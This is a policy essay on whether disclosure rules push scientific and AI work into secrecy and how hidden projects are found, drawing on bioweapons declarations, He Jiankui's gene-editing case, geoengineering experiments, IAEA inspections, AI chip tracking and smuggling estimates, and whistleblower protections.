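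A government with something to hide can therefore leave it out of its report, or send no report, and face no penalty. A duty this weak is unlikely to drive anyone into hiding or to expose anyone. Collecting the information can still be useful, though. Shearer and colleagues interviewed 53 experts, and numerous national delegations said it helped them understand their own laboratories and find gaps in their own laws.

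Governments negotiated a binding system of checks from the 1990s until 2001, when the United States said it could not accept the result. The talks required consensus, so its objection ended them (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting of States*, 2025). A new working group has met since 2023. At its August 2026 session, it agreed on a text about the annual declarations but only part of the one about verification, according to CBW Events (2026). The disputed passages concern what future discussions of verification might cover, so an inspectorate is still a long way off. The group is due to meet next from 7 to 11 December 2026, its last meeting before a conference of all members in 2027 (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026).

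### The American projects missing from the declarations

On 4 September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed three American biodefence projects that the government had left out of its annual declarations. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small production plant from commercial equipment to learn how easily someone else could do it, and had made harmless bacteria there. Another agency planned to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described in a journal and that might defeat existing vaccines. The government said all three projects were defensive, which the convention allows, though officials had disagreed privately about whether building the bomblet was legal.

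The United States was not legally required to declare these projects, but their omission shows that a government can submit declarations regularly and still leave out important work.

The declarations did not cause the secrecy. The government would presumably have classified these projects anyway, because research into how an enemy might attack can also help the enemy do it. If anything, the secrecy weakened the rules. The United States had rejected the draft verification agreement in July 2001, and officials told the *Times* that a significant reason was the need to keep such projects secret. Critics observe that strong disclosure rules and secret programmes don't go together, and part of the reason may be that governments with secret programmes block strong rules.

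Leaving the projects out of the annual declaration probably made them more dangerous in one respect. From the outside, a germ bomb built to study defences looks much like one built for use, so a rival that discovered the bomblet on its own could reasonably have suspected a weapons programme. American agents had tried to plant that same belief in Moscow 30 years earlier. A one-line entry in the declaration would have revealed no design and might have prevented such a misunderstanding.

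### Who knew about He Jiankui's experiment

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. The United States and most of Europe effectively banned gene editing for reproduction, and Chinese guidelines prohibited embryo research that "violates ethical or moral principles", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment* (2018). The British geneticist Robin Lovell-Badge told CNN (2019) that He knew about the guidelines and went ahead anyway. Lovell-Badge also said that He paid for the work with money from selling companies, so no outside funder had reviewed it.

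He Jiankui hid the pregnancies but disclosed some of his research. GEN's *CRISPR's China Crisis* recounts that he presented early results from edited embryos at a major conference in the United States in August 2017. He entered the study in a Chinese trial registry only in November 2018, long after the twins' mother had become pregnant. A journalist found the entry later that month and broke the story before He was ready to announce it.

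Many people could have disclosed the project earlier. Ryan Ferrell, a public relations specialist hired by He Jiankui, listed five dozen people outside the study who knew or suspected what He was doing. Science's *The untold story of the circle of trust behind the world's first* (2019) reports that the list included leading scientists, business executives, and contributors to an American national academies report on gene editing. One of them, an American fertility specialist, had discussed opening a gene-editing clinic with He.

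Some of them objected privately. After learning of the pregnancy, the Nobel laureate Craig Mello told He that he disapproved, but he stayed on as an adviser to He's biotechnology company, according to Choi and Marchione (2019) in *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies*. How much others knew is still disputed. Williams, in *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*, mentions a 2022 report that Michael Deem of Rice University regularly received data on the research subjects, which Deem denies through his lawyers.

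The scientists who spoke publicly about their silence said they had been uneasy but unsure what He intended (Kofler, 2019, *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*). They also had no obvious place to report their concerns. After the scandal, Choi and Marchione found that scientists were still debating whether and how to raise an alarm about a colleague's research. An American who suspected a Chinese experiment could have written to He's university, a Chinese ministry or a newspaper, but none of them had asked for such reports.

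This reluctance was strong. If each of 60 people had independently had a 5% chance of reporting He, the chance of at least one report would have been about 95%, and even at 1% each it would have been 45%. But the people on Ferrell's list did not decide independently, since each could assume that someone more senior also knew and saw no need to act. Requiring them to report, and naming an office to receive the reports, would probably have helped more here than any further duty on He, who was already ignoring the rules that applied to him.

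Of these cases, He Jiankui's best supports the claim that rules lead people to hide their work. He had good reason to expect that someone would stop him if he announced his plan, and in January 2019 Chinese investigators concluded that he had deliberately avoided supervision. But the rules he feared were prohibitions and ethical reviews. A rule that only required him to describe the experiment would have worried him mainly because it would have alerted people who could enforce the prohibitions.

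The secrecy made the experiment worse, because experts could not examine the plan before He Jiankui used the embryos. When they saw his data, they found that his edits did not match the natural mutation known to protect people from HIV. Yet without rules, he might have done the same experiment openly, and other clinics might have copied it. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019, which presumably discouraged imitators. The rules probably reduced the harm overall, even if they also encouraged him to hide his work.

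### A reporting law for weather modification

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight away. The main American disclosure law for such work, the Weather Modification Reporting Act of 1971, predates the field. It requires anyone who tries to change the weather in the United States to tell the federal government, normally at least ten days in advance. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) collects the reports and makes them public. Its regulations specifically mention releasing particles to change how much sunlight the earth or clouds absorb. NOAA doesn't approve or reject projects, and the maximum fine for breaking the law is $10,000.

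The law exempts work done solely for the federal government. When Congress passed it in December 1971, the US Air Force was secretly seeding clouds over Southeast Asia to wash out enemy supply routes. That programme had begun in 1967, so the law did not cause its secrecy either.

One small company provides evidence against the idea that reporting duties push work abroad. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022 without asking anyone's permission. After Mexico announced a ban in January 2023, the company moved its launches to the United States, where it only had to disclose them and has filed reports with NOAA. This evidence is limited, because the American duty to give ten days' notice is very light and a company that sells "cooling credits" to the public benefits from publicity.

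### The experiment in Alameda

In April 2024, researchers from the University of Washington and their partners began spraying sea-salt particles from the deck of the USS *Hornet*, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum in Alameda, California. They wanted to study equipment that might one day brighten clouds over the ocean. City officials learned about the experiment from the press after it had started. In May they ordered it to stop, saying it violated the museum's lease. Consultants for the city found no measurable health risk, but in June the council voted unanimously against letting the experiment resume.

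The organizers did not disclose the experiment for a time, but they clearly did not plan to keep it secret, since they had invited reporters to the opening. Reports under the 1971 law go to NOAA, not to the local council, so the organizers had no duty to tell Alameda when they delayed doing so.

The organizers may have feared that early notice would end the project. Researchers at Harvard had announced plans to test a high-altitude balloon in northern Sweden in 2021. The flight would have released no particles, but environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected, and Harvard's advisory committee had the flight called off. A researcher who remembered public objections stopping a harmless test could easily conclude that it was safer to tell people late. This is the most believable way disclosure might encourage hiding.

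Keeping quiet about an outdoor geoengineering experiment did not work in Alameda. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* describes recently proposed outdoor experiments as small and without significant risk to people or the environment. The Alameda council rejected the experiment on its waterfront despite similar advice. The council might have refused even with good notice, but the late notice gave it a grievance unrelated to the salt the experiment sprayed.

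### What Stardust has agreed to publish

Stardust Solutions, a company led by Israeli physicists, is the best-funded geoengineering start-up. *Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million to Build a Solar-Reflecting* (Meyer, 2025) reported in October 2025 that the company had raised $60 million in venture capital and hoped to have its technology ready by 2030. The company wanted to patent its reflective particle and said it would not deploy the technology unless governments authorized it. At that point it had not told the public what the particle was made of. DW later reported that the company was also lobbying the US government. Its chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, described this as informing policymakers about the company's work and the need for oversight.

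Stardust kept its laboratory research secret even though no law required it to publish. The need to protect a future patent is enough to explain the secrecy. Patents limit how long this kind of secrecy can last, because patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after the first filing.

Public criticism seems to have sped up Stardust's disclosures. In April 2026 the company issued 14 pages of safety principles for the field, which *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules* (Hiar, 2026) describes as an attempt to ease concerns about commercial interests. Yedvab wrote that over the following months the company would publish its scientific work, disclose its core technologies and the composition of its particles, and open its work to independent validation. Stardust also began a study with the University of Leeds on how the choice of particle affects the atmosphere, according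 to the university's *Scientific advisory for Solar Radiation Modification*. In May the company revealed details of its particles and how it would disperse them (Solar Geoengineering Updates, 2026).

Stardust's disclosure did not satisfy critics. One scientist wrote on SRM360, a website about reflecting sunlight, that the company had revealed something between silica and calcite, two materials researchers had already studied, and had yet to reveal its second-generation particle. The scientist also argued that transparency means being clear about funding, aims and plans from the start, because a company that chooses what to release can withhold negative results. Clinical trial registries exist to prevent this, but geoengineering has no equivalent that companies must use. *Reading the Signals*, from The Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering, argues that a private company cannot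 provide such shared institutions by itself.

Stardust has promised to publish most of what a scientist would want to know about the particle, but the company decides when it has kept that promise. A law could require it to register each study before starting it, with a short delay for anything it intends to patent. Such a law might push some work abroad, but so far Stardust has responded to pressure by disclosing more.

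### Whether AI developers avoid the rules

AI developers could respond to disclosure laws by keeping models in-house, moving to another country, or training models just below a legal threshold. Each response would be rational in some circumstances, so the question is whether any developer does these things because of the laws.

Developers commonly keep models in-house, but the practice began before the disclosure laws. OpenAI, for example, was testing GPT-4 internally in 2022. In August 2025, before California passed SB 53, AI Frontiers described Gemini for Google, a coding assistant that Google trained on its own data and gave only to its own engineers. Delaney and Acharya listed testing and competition as motives for such secrecy, but not disclosure laws. This evidence suggests that the laws did not cause developers to start hiding models, but it can't show whether the laws have made them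 hold models back for longer.

Disclosure rules are unlikely to have a large effect on whether companies hide models they want to sell, because hiding a model means losing revenue. A developer can put off the public report required by California's SB 53 by delaying the model's release. But if the model would earn $100 million a month, a month's delay would cost a hundred times the law's maximum penalty for a single violation. A developer worried about the report would do better to publish a vague one. The incentive to avoid release is stronger for a model the developer never planned to sell, since releasing it would bring a reporting duty and little income. A large developer would still have to give California confidential risk summaries.

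Claims about moving abroad rely heavily on what companies say they might do. In August 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed, would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, answered that the bill covered anyone doing business in California, wherever their offices were. Under current state laws too, a company would usually have to give up its local customers to gain anything by moving its headquarters. SB 1047 went well beyond disclosure, so departures over it would have been weak evidence about the effects of reporting duties.

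Companies do sometimes give up customers because of regulation. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next models that handle both images and text from the European Union, because it considered European regulation too unpredictable. Its main concern was data protection law. Europeans lost access to the models, but Meta announced the decision and offered the models elsewhere, so they were not hidden.

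If developers were limiting their training runs to avoid SB 53, unusually many models would fall just below its threshold of 10²⁶ operations and unusually few just above it. Economists look for the same pattern to find taxpayers who keep their income below the next tax band. Outsiders can't reliably check for it in AI because developers rarely publish their training compute. The forecast that about 30 models will pass the threshold by 2027 suggests that many developers expect to cross it, though a few could still be staying below it.

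A model that falls below a threshold is weak evidence that its developer was avoiding the rules. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its V3 model in December 2024 and reported that it used 37 billion parameters for each word fragment and trained on 14.8 trillion fragments. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per fragment, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek had limited access to advanced chips, which was enough reason to economize on computation. It also published the weights and a detailed technical report, so it does not appear to have been trying to avoid attention.

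These examples neither show nor rule out that a developer has hidden a model, or moved or shrunk a training run, because of a disclosure rule. The laws are young, and the records that could settle the question are mostly private. California could learn a lot by asking each developer when its staff first used each model for their own work and when customers could first use it. If the gap between those dates grew after January 2026 at large developers but not at smaller ones, the law would be a likely cause. But large companies also gain the most from using AI in their own research, which could explain a longer gap, so the state would also have to ask them why they waited.

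## Whether hidden projects can be found

Nobody knows how many AI projects developers are hiding, but nuclear inspectors have searched for hidden projects since 1991, with some success. Their record suggests that inspectors who check only declared sites can miss a large secret programme, and that the first clue usually comes from an insider or a spy. The largest AI data centres are easy to see from space, but smaller ones are harder to spot, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount of hardware a dangerous project would need.

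### Iraq's undeclared uranium programme

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons and agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. IAEA inspectors measure the uranium and plutonium that a country has declared, compare the results with its records, and use seals and cameras to watch the material between visits. These checks can expose a government that takes declared material for a bomb. But until the 1990s, routine inspections covered only agreed points at declared sites. The IAEA could request a special inspection elsewhere, but it needed a reason and had little information beyond what governments chose to declare.

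Iraq passed these inspections throughout the 1980s. Inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre, and accounted for the reactor fuel there. From about 1982, Iraqi scientists also worked secretly on enriching uranium, which means raising its share of the form that sustains a chain reaction. They did some of this work in buildings at Tuwaitha that inspectors had no routine right to enter. Iraq later built production plants elsewhere.

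The programme was discovered only because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. The 1991 ceasefire terms let inspectors go anywhere in the country. An Iraqi engineer who had defected told American officials about the enrichment work, and satellite images then helped inspectors decide where to go. In June, inspectors photographed trucks leaving a military site with calutrons, machines that use large magnets to separate forms of uranium, while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the programme in July. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the air war began, and inspectors eventually identified more than 20.

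Inspectors in Iraq had the right to go anywhere, but they still did not find everything. They had been in the country for four years when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, fled to Jordan in August 1995. Iraq then admitted for the first time that in 1990 it had started a crash programme to make a bomb from reactor fuel that the IAEA had been checking.

### What the 1997 Additional Protocol added

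The IAEA had been good at checking whether declarations were correct but had done very little to check whether they were complete. It first made more use of its existing powers. In 1992 its board confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections at undeclared places, and the agency began to accept satellite images and intelligence from member governments.

It also adopted a new test in which inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and laboratories examine the dust for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium. These particles show what kind of work people have done in the room. In 1992, samples from North Korea indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted.

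Other improvements needed new legal authority. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol, which a country can add to its existing safeguards agreement. It made three main changes:

- Governments declare much more, including uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, exports of specialized equipment, and every building on a nuclear site.
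- Inspectors can visit any part of a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or with two hours' notice if they are already there for another inspection.
- The IAEA can ask to take samples at places the government has not declared.

The protocol would have opened the other buildings at Tuwaitha to inspectors. The longer declarations also give inspectors more to compare. If a country imports equipment useful mainly for enrichment but declares no enrichment work, inspectors know what to ask about. This is the main reason to think declarations and searches support each other.

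More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but joining is voluntary. It also does not let inspectors search a country freely. They need a reason to ask about an undeclared place, which usually comes from trade records, satellite images or another government's spies.

### How Natanz and Fordow came to light

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear plant at Natanz. Analysts at an American research institute then used commercial satellite images to identify the site as a probable enrichment plant. American intelligence agencies reportedly already knew about the site. IAEA officials first visited it in February 2003.

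Iran may not have broken any rule by building the Natanz plant in secret, because its agreement at the time required it to declare a new facility only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. But the centrifuge programme behind the plant had begun in 1985, and Iran had clearly violated the agreement by testing centrifuges with uranium without telling the IAEA. Dust from a workshop in Tehran helped inspectors establish this in 2003, even though Iran had renovated the building before letting them take samples.

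Iran wrote to the IAEA on 21 September 2009 that it was building a second enrichment plant. This was Fordow, a smaller plant inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced the site publicly. Their intelligence agencies had been watching it for some time, and American officials believed that Iran wrote the letter because it had learned of the surveillance. Inspectors entered the plant in October, before it had started to enrich uranium.

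| Project | Work began | Exposed | Time hidden | Who supplied the first evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's enrichment programme | About 1982 | Mid-1991 | About 9 years | A defector, after Iraq had lost a war |
| Iran's centrifuge programme | 1985; construction at Natanz from about 2000 | August 2002 | About 17 years, but only about 2 for the Natanz plant | An exiled opposition group |
| Fordow | 2006 or 2007, with some earlier building work | September 2009 | At least 2 to 3 years | American, British and French intelligence |

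Routine inspections did not provide the first evidence in any of these cases. Inspectors were still essential, because they could confirm what a defector or an exile had claimed and measure how far the work had gone. Intelligence agencies probably found Fordow sooner because they were already watching Iran closely. The Additional Protocol does not explain the earlier discovery, since Iran applied it voluntarily only from 2003 to early 2006. The table omits undiscovered projects.

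Slow discovery of nuclear projects was tolerable partly because enriching uranium is slow. After about nine years, Iraq still had not enriched enough uranium for a bomb. Iran's plants at Natanz and Fordow were both unfinished when outsiders exposed them. With AI, buying the chips and building the data centre is the slow part, and a training run may then take only a few months. A search that takes two years to succeed would therefore have to begin well before training does.

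### How many AI chips outsiders can locate

AI chips leave no radioactive dust, so people looking for an undeclared data centre have to rely on its electricity use, cooling equipment, paperwork and staff. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well these clues work for data centres of different sizes.

They started with data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power used for AI. Epoch had used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate facilities that held about 3 million (15%) of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It had traced 15.7 million (78%) to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners.

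Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these chips too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, which they treat as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. This limit depends on the accuracy of the data behind it. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), the group discovered in April that it had failed to subtract chips owned by the software company Oracle from its "Other" category. The error had inflated the category by around 1 million H100-equivalents, about as much computing power as Koopmanschap and Barten's upper limit.

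The 15% figure makes detection look worse than it is, because Epoch looked only for large facilities and had no power to demand records. The AI Futures Project expects its US-China deal to do much better. According to Astral Codex Ten, governments could find about 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to most of the rest. Rodriguez and Cox similarly report that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare.

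Researchers achieved 15% with public information, whereas 98.5% is an untested forecast of what two cooperating governments could achieve with companies' private records. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that each government would still have to trust the other's initial declaration of its computing power. This is a serious problem for existing chips, because a batch missing from the first count might never appear in a later one. It is less serious for new chips, which inspectors could follow from the factory.

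Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images reliably reveal data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Sites of this size need large cooling equipment that few ordinary buildings have. In a test by Joshua Clymer, software that examined satellite images recognized every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, though the sample included only four. The 10-megawatt figure comes from this single analysis, so a better-funded effort might find smaller sites.

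Electricity records alone do not identify an AI project, because many factories, hospitals and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of electricity around the clock. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, few enough for investigators to check each one. But between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts, enough to power about 100 H100-equivalents.

All these figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might conceal a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end of that range would be difficult. Intelligence agencies may find more than public researchers can, but outsiders don't know how much more. In 2026 IFP, an American think tank, recommended that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing power without other countries' cooperation.

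### Why detection fails before other controls

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI treaty into three tasks. Inspectors have to stop known data centres from breaking the rules, make sure new chips go to known data centres, and find chips that are already hidden. They reviewed eight proposals and found that these focused more on controlling known data centres than on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones.

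As dangerous models need less computing power, finding hidden chips gets harder faster than inspecting known data centres or tracking new chips. Inspectors at a known data centre can examine every chip, however small the forbidden training run, and can have the power cut off as a last resort. They can track new chips from the start because very few factories make them. But people searching for hidden chips don't know where to look, and a smaller site gives off weaker signals, resembles many more ordinary buildings and has fewer employees who might talk.

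At the speed per chip that the MIRI draft treaty assumes, sites of different sizes would need the following times to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations and SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶:

| H100-equivalents at the site | Do satellite images reveal it, if nobody hides it? | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Usually | 28 hours | 4 months |
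| 1,000 | Probably not | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | No | 4 months | 32 years |

If the most dangerous models take 10²⁶ operations to train, a project needs about 10,000 H100-equivalents to train one within four months, and satellite images will usually reveal the site. The MIRI draft cites a rate of algorithmic progress that cuts the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, an equally capable model would take 10²⁴ operations after a little over four years, and a site with 100 H100-equivalents could train it in four months. That site would look like an ordinary commercial building in satellite images.

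Astral Codex Ten accepts that deals that don't rely on trust will become impossible once a university has enough hardware to train a dangerous AI, because scattered machines could be hidden anywhere. This is one reason the AI Futures Project wants its deal to achieve its aims within a couple of decades. For now, ordinary computers are a much smaller concern. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful training run spread across different locations had reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialized AI chips.

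### How much computing power a covert project could keep

The AI Futures Project estimates with 80% confidence that a well-run Chinese effort to divert chips could secure between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power by the start of the deal without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence" of a violation. The estimate assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States carries out its side competently.

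In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million. In one branch, the covert project has about 500,000, or 0.25% of the total. Timewell (2026), a Japanese website, warns that the scenario's supporting documents were still being revised in late September, so quoted figures may depend on the version.

Even the low end of the interval is 20 times the size of a site that satellite images usually reveal, although a government could divide the chips among several sites. A member of the project estimated about a 10% chance that a covert effort would build AI better than top human experts before 2040 without being detected. He thought the deal had about a 50% chance of collapsing or badly weakening by then. If these guesses are right, supporters of the deal should worry more about preserving it than about secret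 data centres.

The growth of legal computing power would also leave a covert project further behind. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the declared stock grew that fast and the covert project got no new chips, its share would fall from 1% to about 0.06% in three years. The covert project would then be unlikely to overtake the declared ones, but it could still build something dangerous if it had enough chips and good enough algorithms. Under total research transparency, it could read most of the world's new algorithms.

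Critics of the estimate focus on this point. One reader asked what would stop a secret project from rediscovering lines of research that everyone else had banned. The project behind the estimate answers that a shortage of chips would make this slow, but that is convincing only if important discoveries continue to need many chips. In a discussion of MIRI's draft treaty, another participant argued that staff would be scarce, because few people know how to build frontier AI and many of them would refuse to join an illegal project. This argument is weaker for state projects, because a government could put more pressure on its own scientists than a criminal group could.

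Friedman adds that many of the monitoring systems the plan needs do not exist yet, which the project acknowledges. The phrase "unambiguous evidence" also does not cover the ambiguous evidence that a large diversion would probably leave, such as a missing shipment or an unexplained power line. Somebody would have to decide whether such evidence pointed to an accounting error or a secret project. American officials misjudged this kind of evidence in Iraq before the 2003 invasion.

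### What chip smuggling shows

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can evade the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's.

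Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. First, it added up the chips in indictments and news investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest case, the US Justice Department accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia hardware. Most of the allegations are unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China, so Epoch reduced the total, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. This method gave a median of about 530,000.

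The second method started with sales inside China, where selling the chips is legal and dealers advertise them. Multiplying the number of dealers by the likely sales of each gave a median of about 700,000. The two results are similar, which is mildly reassuring, but some of the same cases appear in both.

The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Epoch AI assumed a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators confirmed 100,000 smuggled chips, an 80% detection rate would imply a total of 125,000, while a 10% rate would imply a million. Nobody can measure this rate directly, which is a general problem with estimates of hidden activity.

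Other evidence points to large-scale smuggling. A 2025 report by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock figures that some sellers gave implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although the report calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. In separate customs records, China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

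The smuggling figures make the AI Futures estimate look somewhat optimistic. The median estimate of smugglers' share of world computing power, about 3%, is twice the top of the project's interval, and even Epoch's low figure of 290,000 is about 1.3%. The comparison is imperfect because smugglers had several years and faced weak enforcement, while the AI Futures Project assumes one year and a competent American effort. Most smuggled chips also presumably went to ordinary Chinese companies, which would have to declare them under a deal. A secret government stockpile would be smaller, but harder to detect because a government has no need to advertise.

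Investigators learned roughly how many chips had entered China but not where most of them were. Such an estimate would be enough to show that a declaration was incomplete, though inspectors would still need someone to tell them which building to visit.

### What insiders can reveal, and to whom

A defector exposed Iraq's enrichment programme, and Soviet scientists who fled to the West exposed Biopreparat. AI employees can already report some kinds of hidden work without leaving their country, but their protection depends on where they work and what they know.

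SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or respond to the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its work creates a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. A developer may not punish an employee for making such a report or use a contract to prevent one. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

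These rules would help a safety researcher who learned that a company had left a dangerous test result out of its summary to the state. They would help an engineer outside the safety team much less, though California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a legal violation. Neither these rules nor the general law protects someone who tells a newspaper that the company has an unusually capable internal model, if the model is lawful and poses no specific danger.

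European protection is broader. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered violations of the AI Act. It protects current and former employees, contractors and job applicants, and the company has to prove that any later punishment had nothing to do with the report. People can go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. They are not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believed they had to do so to reveal a violation. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. However, the directive works through the employment laws of EU countries, so it probably does little for a researcher in San Francisco.

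The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report dangers to public safety or national security to regulators or Congress. It would apply even if no law specifically forbids the conduct they report. Companies could not make employees sign these rights away.

That last provision matters because AI companies have used contracts to keep people quiet. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologized and released former employees from the promise. Ordinary confidentiality agreements remain common, and an employee may need a lawyer to find out whether a legal exception applies. Whatever the reason for them, the OpenAI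 dismissals of October 2026 will presumably make people more cautious.

Rewards might persuade more people to come forward. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. The same percentages would achieve little under SB 53, where the maximum penalty of $1 million would yield a reward of $100,000 to $300,000, less than many AI researchers earn in a year. Under the EU's maximum fine, the reward would be at least €1.5 million.

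The chance of exposure depends heavily on the number of insiders. Suppose each person on a secret project has a 0.2% chance each year of reporting it. Over five years, a project with 200 staff would have an 86% chance of exposure, while one with 20 staff would have an 18% chance. Real employees influence one another, and a government can choose loyal ones, so these figures are probably too high for a state project. They still suggest that small projects are more likely to escape both satellites and whistleblowers.

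State secrecy limits what insiders can do even when they are willing to talk. The EU directive does not override rules on classified information. An American with a security clearance can lawfully take classified concerns to an inspector general or the intelligence committees in Congress, but risks prison for telling a journalist or a foreign inspector. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends protected reporting channels inside any AGI project that the US government runs. Such channels could help officials catch a reckless manager, but they would not reveal the project to the public or to a treaty partner if the government had decided to hide it.

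### Projects that remain beyond reach

Algorithmic research on a small amount of hardware is the hardest kind of project to find. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of those innovations with less than 8 H100-equivalents of computing power, half the amount that the MIRI draft would let people keep outside declared facilities. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size and calls such clusters "effectively undetectable".

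Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers in a hidden project would eventually need more chips to learn whether their discovery works at a larger scale. Using more chips would make the project easier to find, so monitoring under a treaty might detect the work at the testing stage. But a government could keep a promising idea until the treaty collapsed and then test it quickly.

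For now, it may be easier to watch researchers than machines. Scher thinks that probably tens of thousands of people at most can advance frontier AI. He guesses that making the research a crime would cut total effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because most people and investors obey the law, though he calls this figure speculative. Inspectors could interview known experts and look for gaps in their published work, as the IAEA does when it studies scientific journals for signs of undeclared nuclear research. This approach will work only for a limited time, because AI systems are taking over more of the research and are much easier to copy and hide than scientists.

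Undisclosed work inside known data centres is a different problem, and probably a far more common one. Satellite images can show that a company has a huge data centre, and estimates of its electricity use can show that the chips are busy. Neither reveals whether the chips are being used to answer customers' questions, train a model the company will announce next month, or run one it never plans to mention. According to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, companies are not required to disclose most of the relevant information about how they automate their research. The undisclosed work is usually lawful, so an employee has no violation to report.

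Inspectors faced much the same problem at Tuwaitha, where they knew the site well but had no right to enter the other buildings. The remedy was access, which would probably work for AI too. A regulator with the right to see how a company divides its computing power among its projects could find a large unannounced model in the records the company already keeps to manage its chips. Under SB 53, California receives only a summary that the company writes itself.
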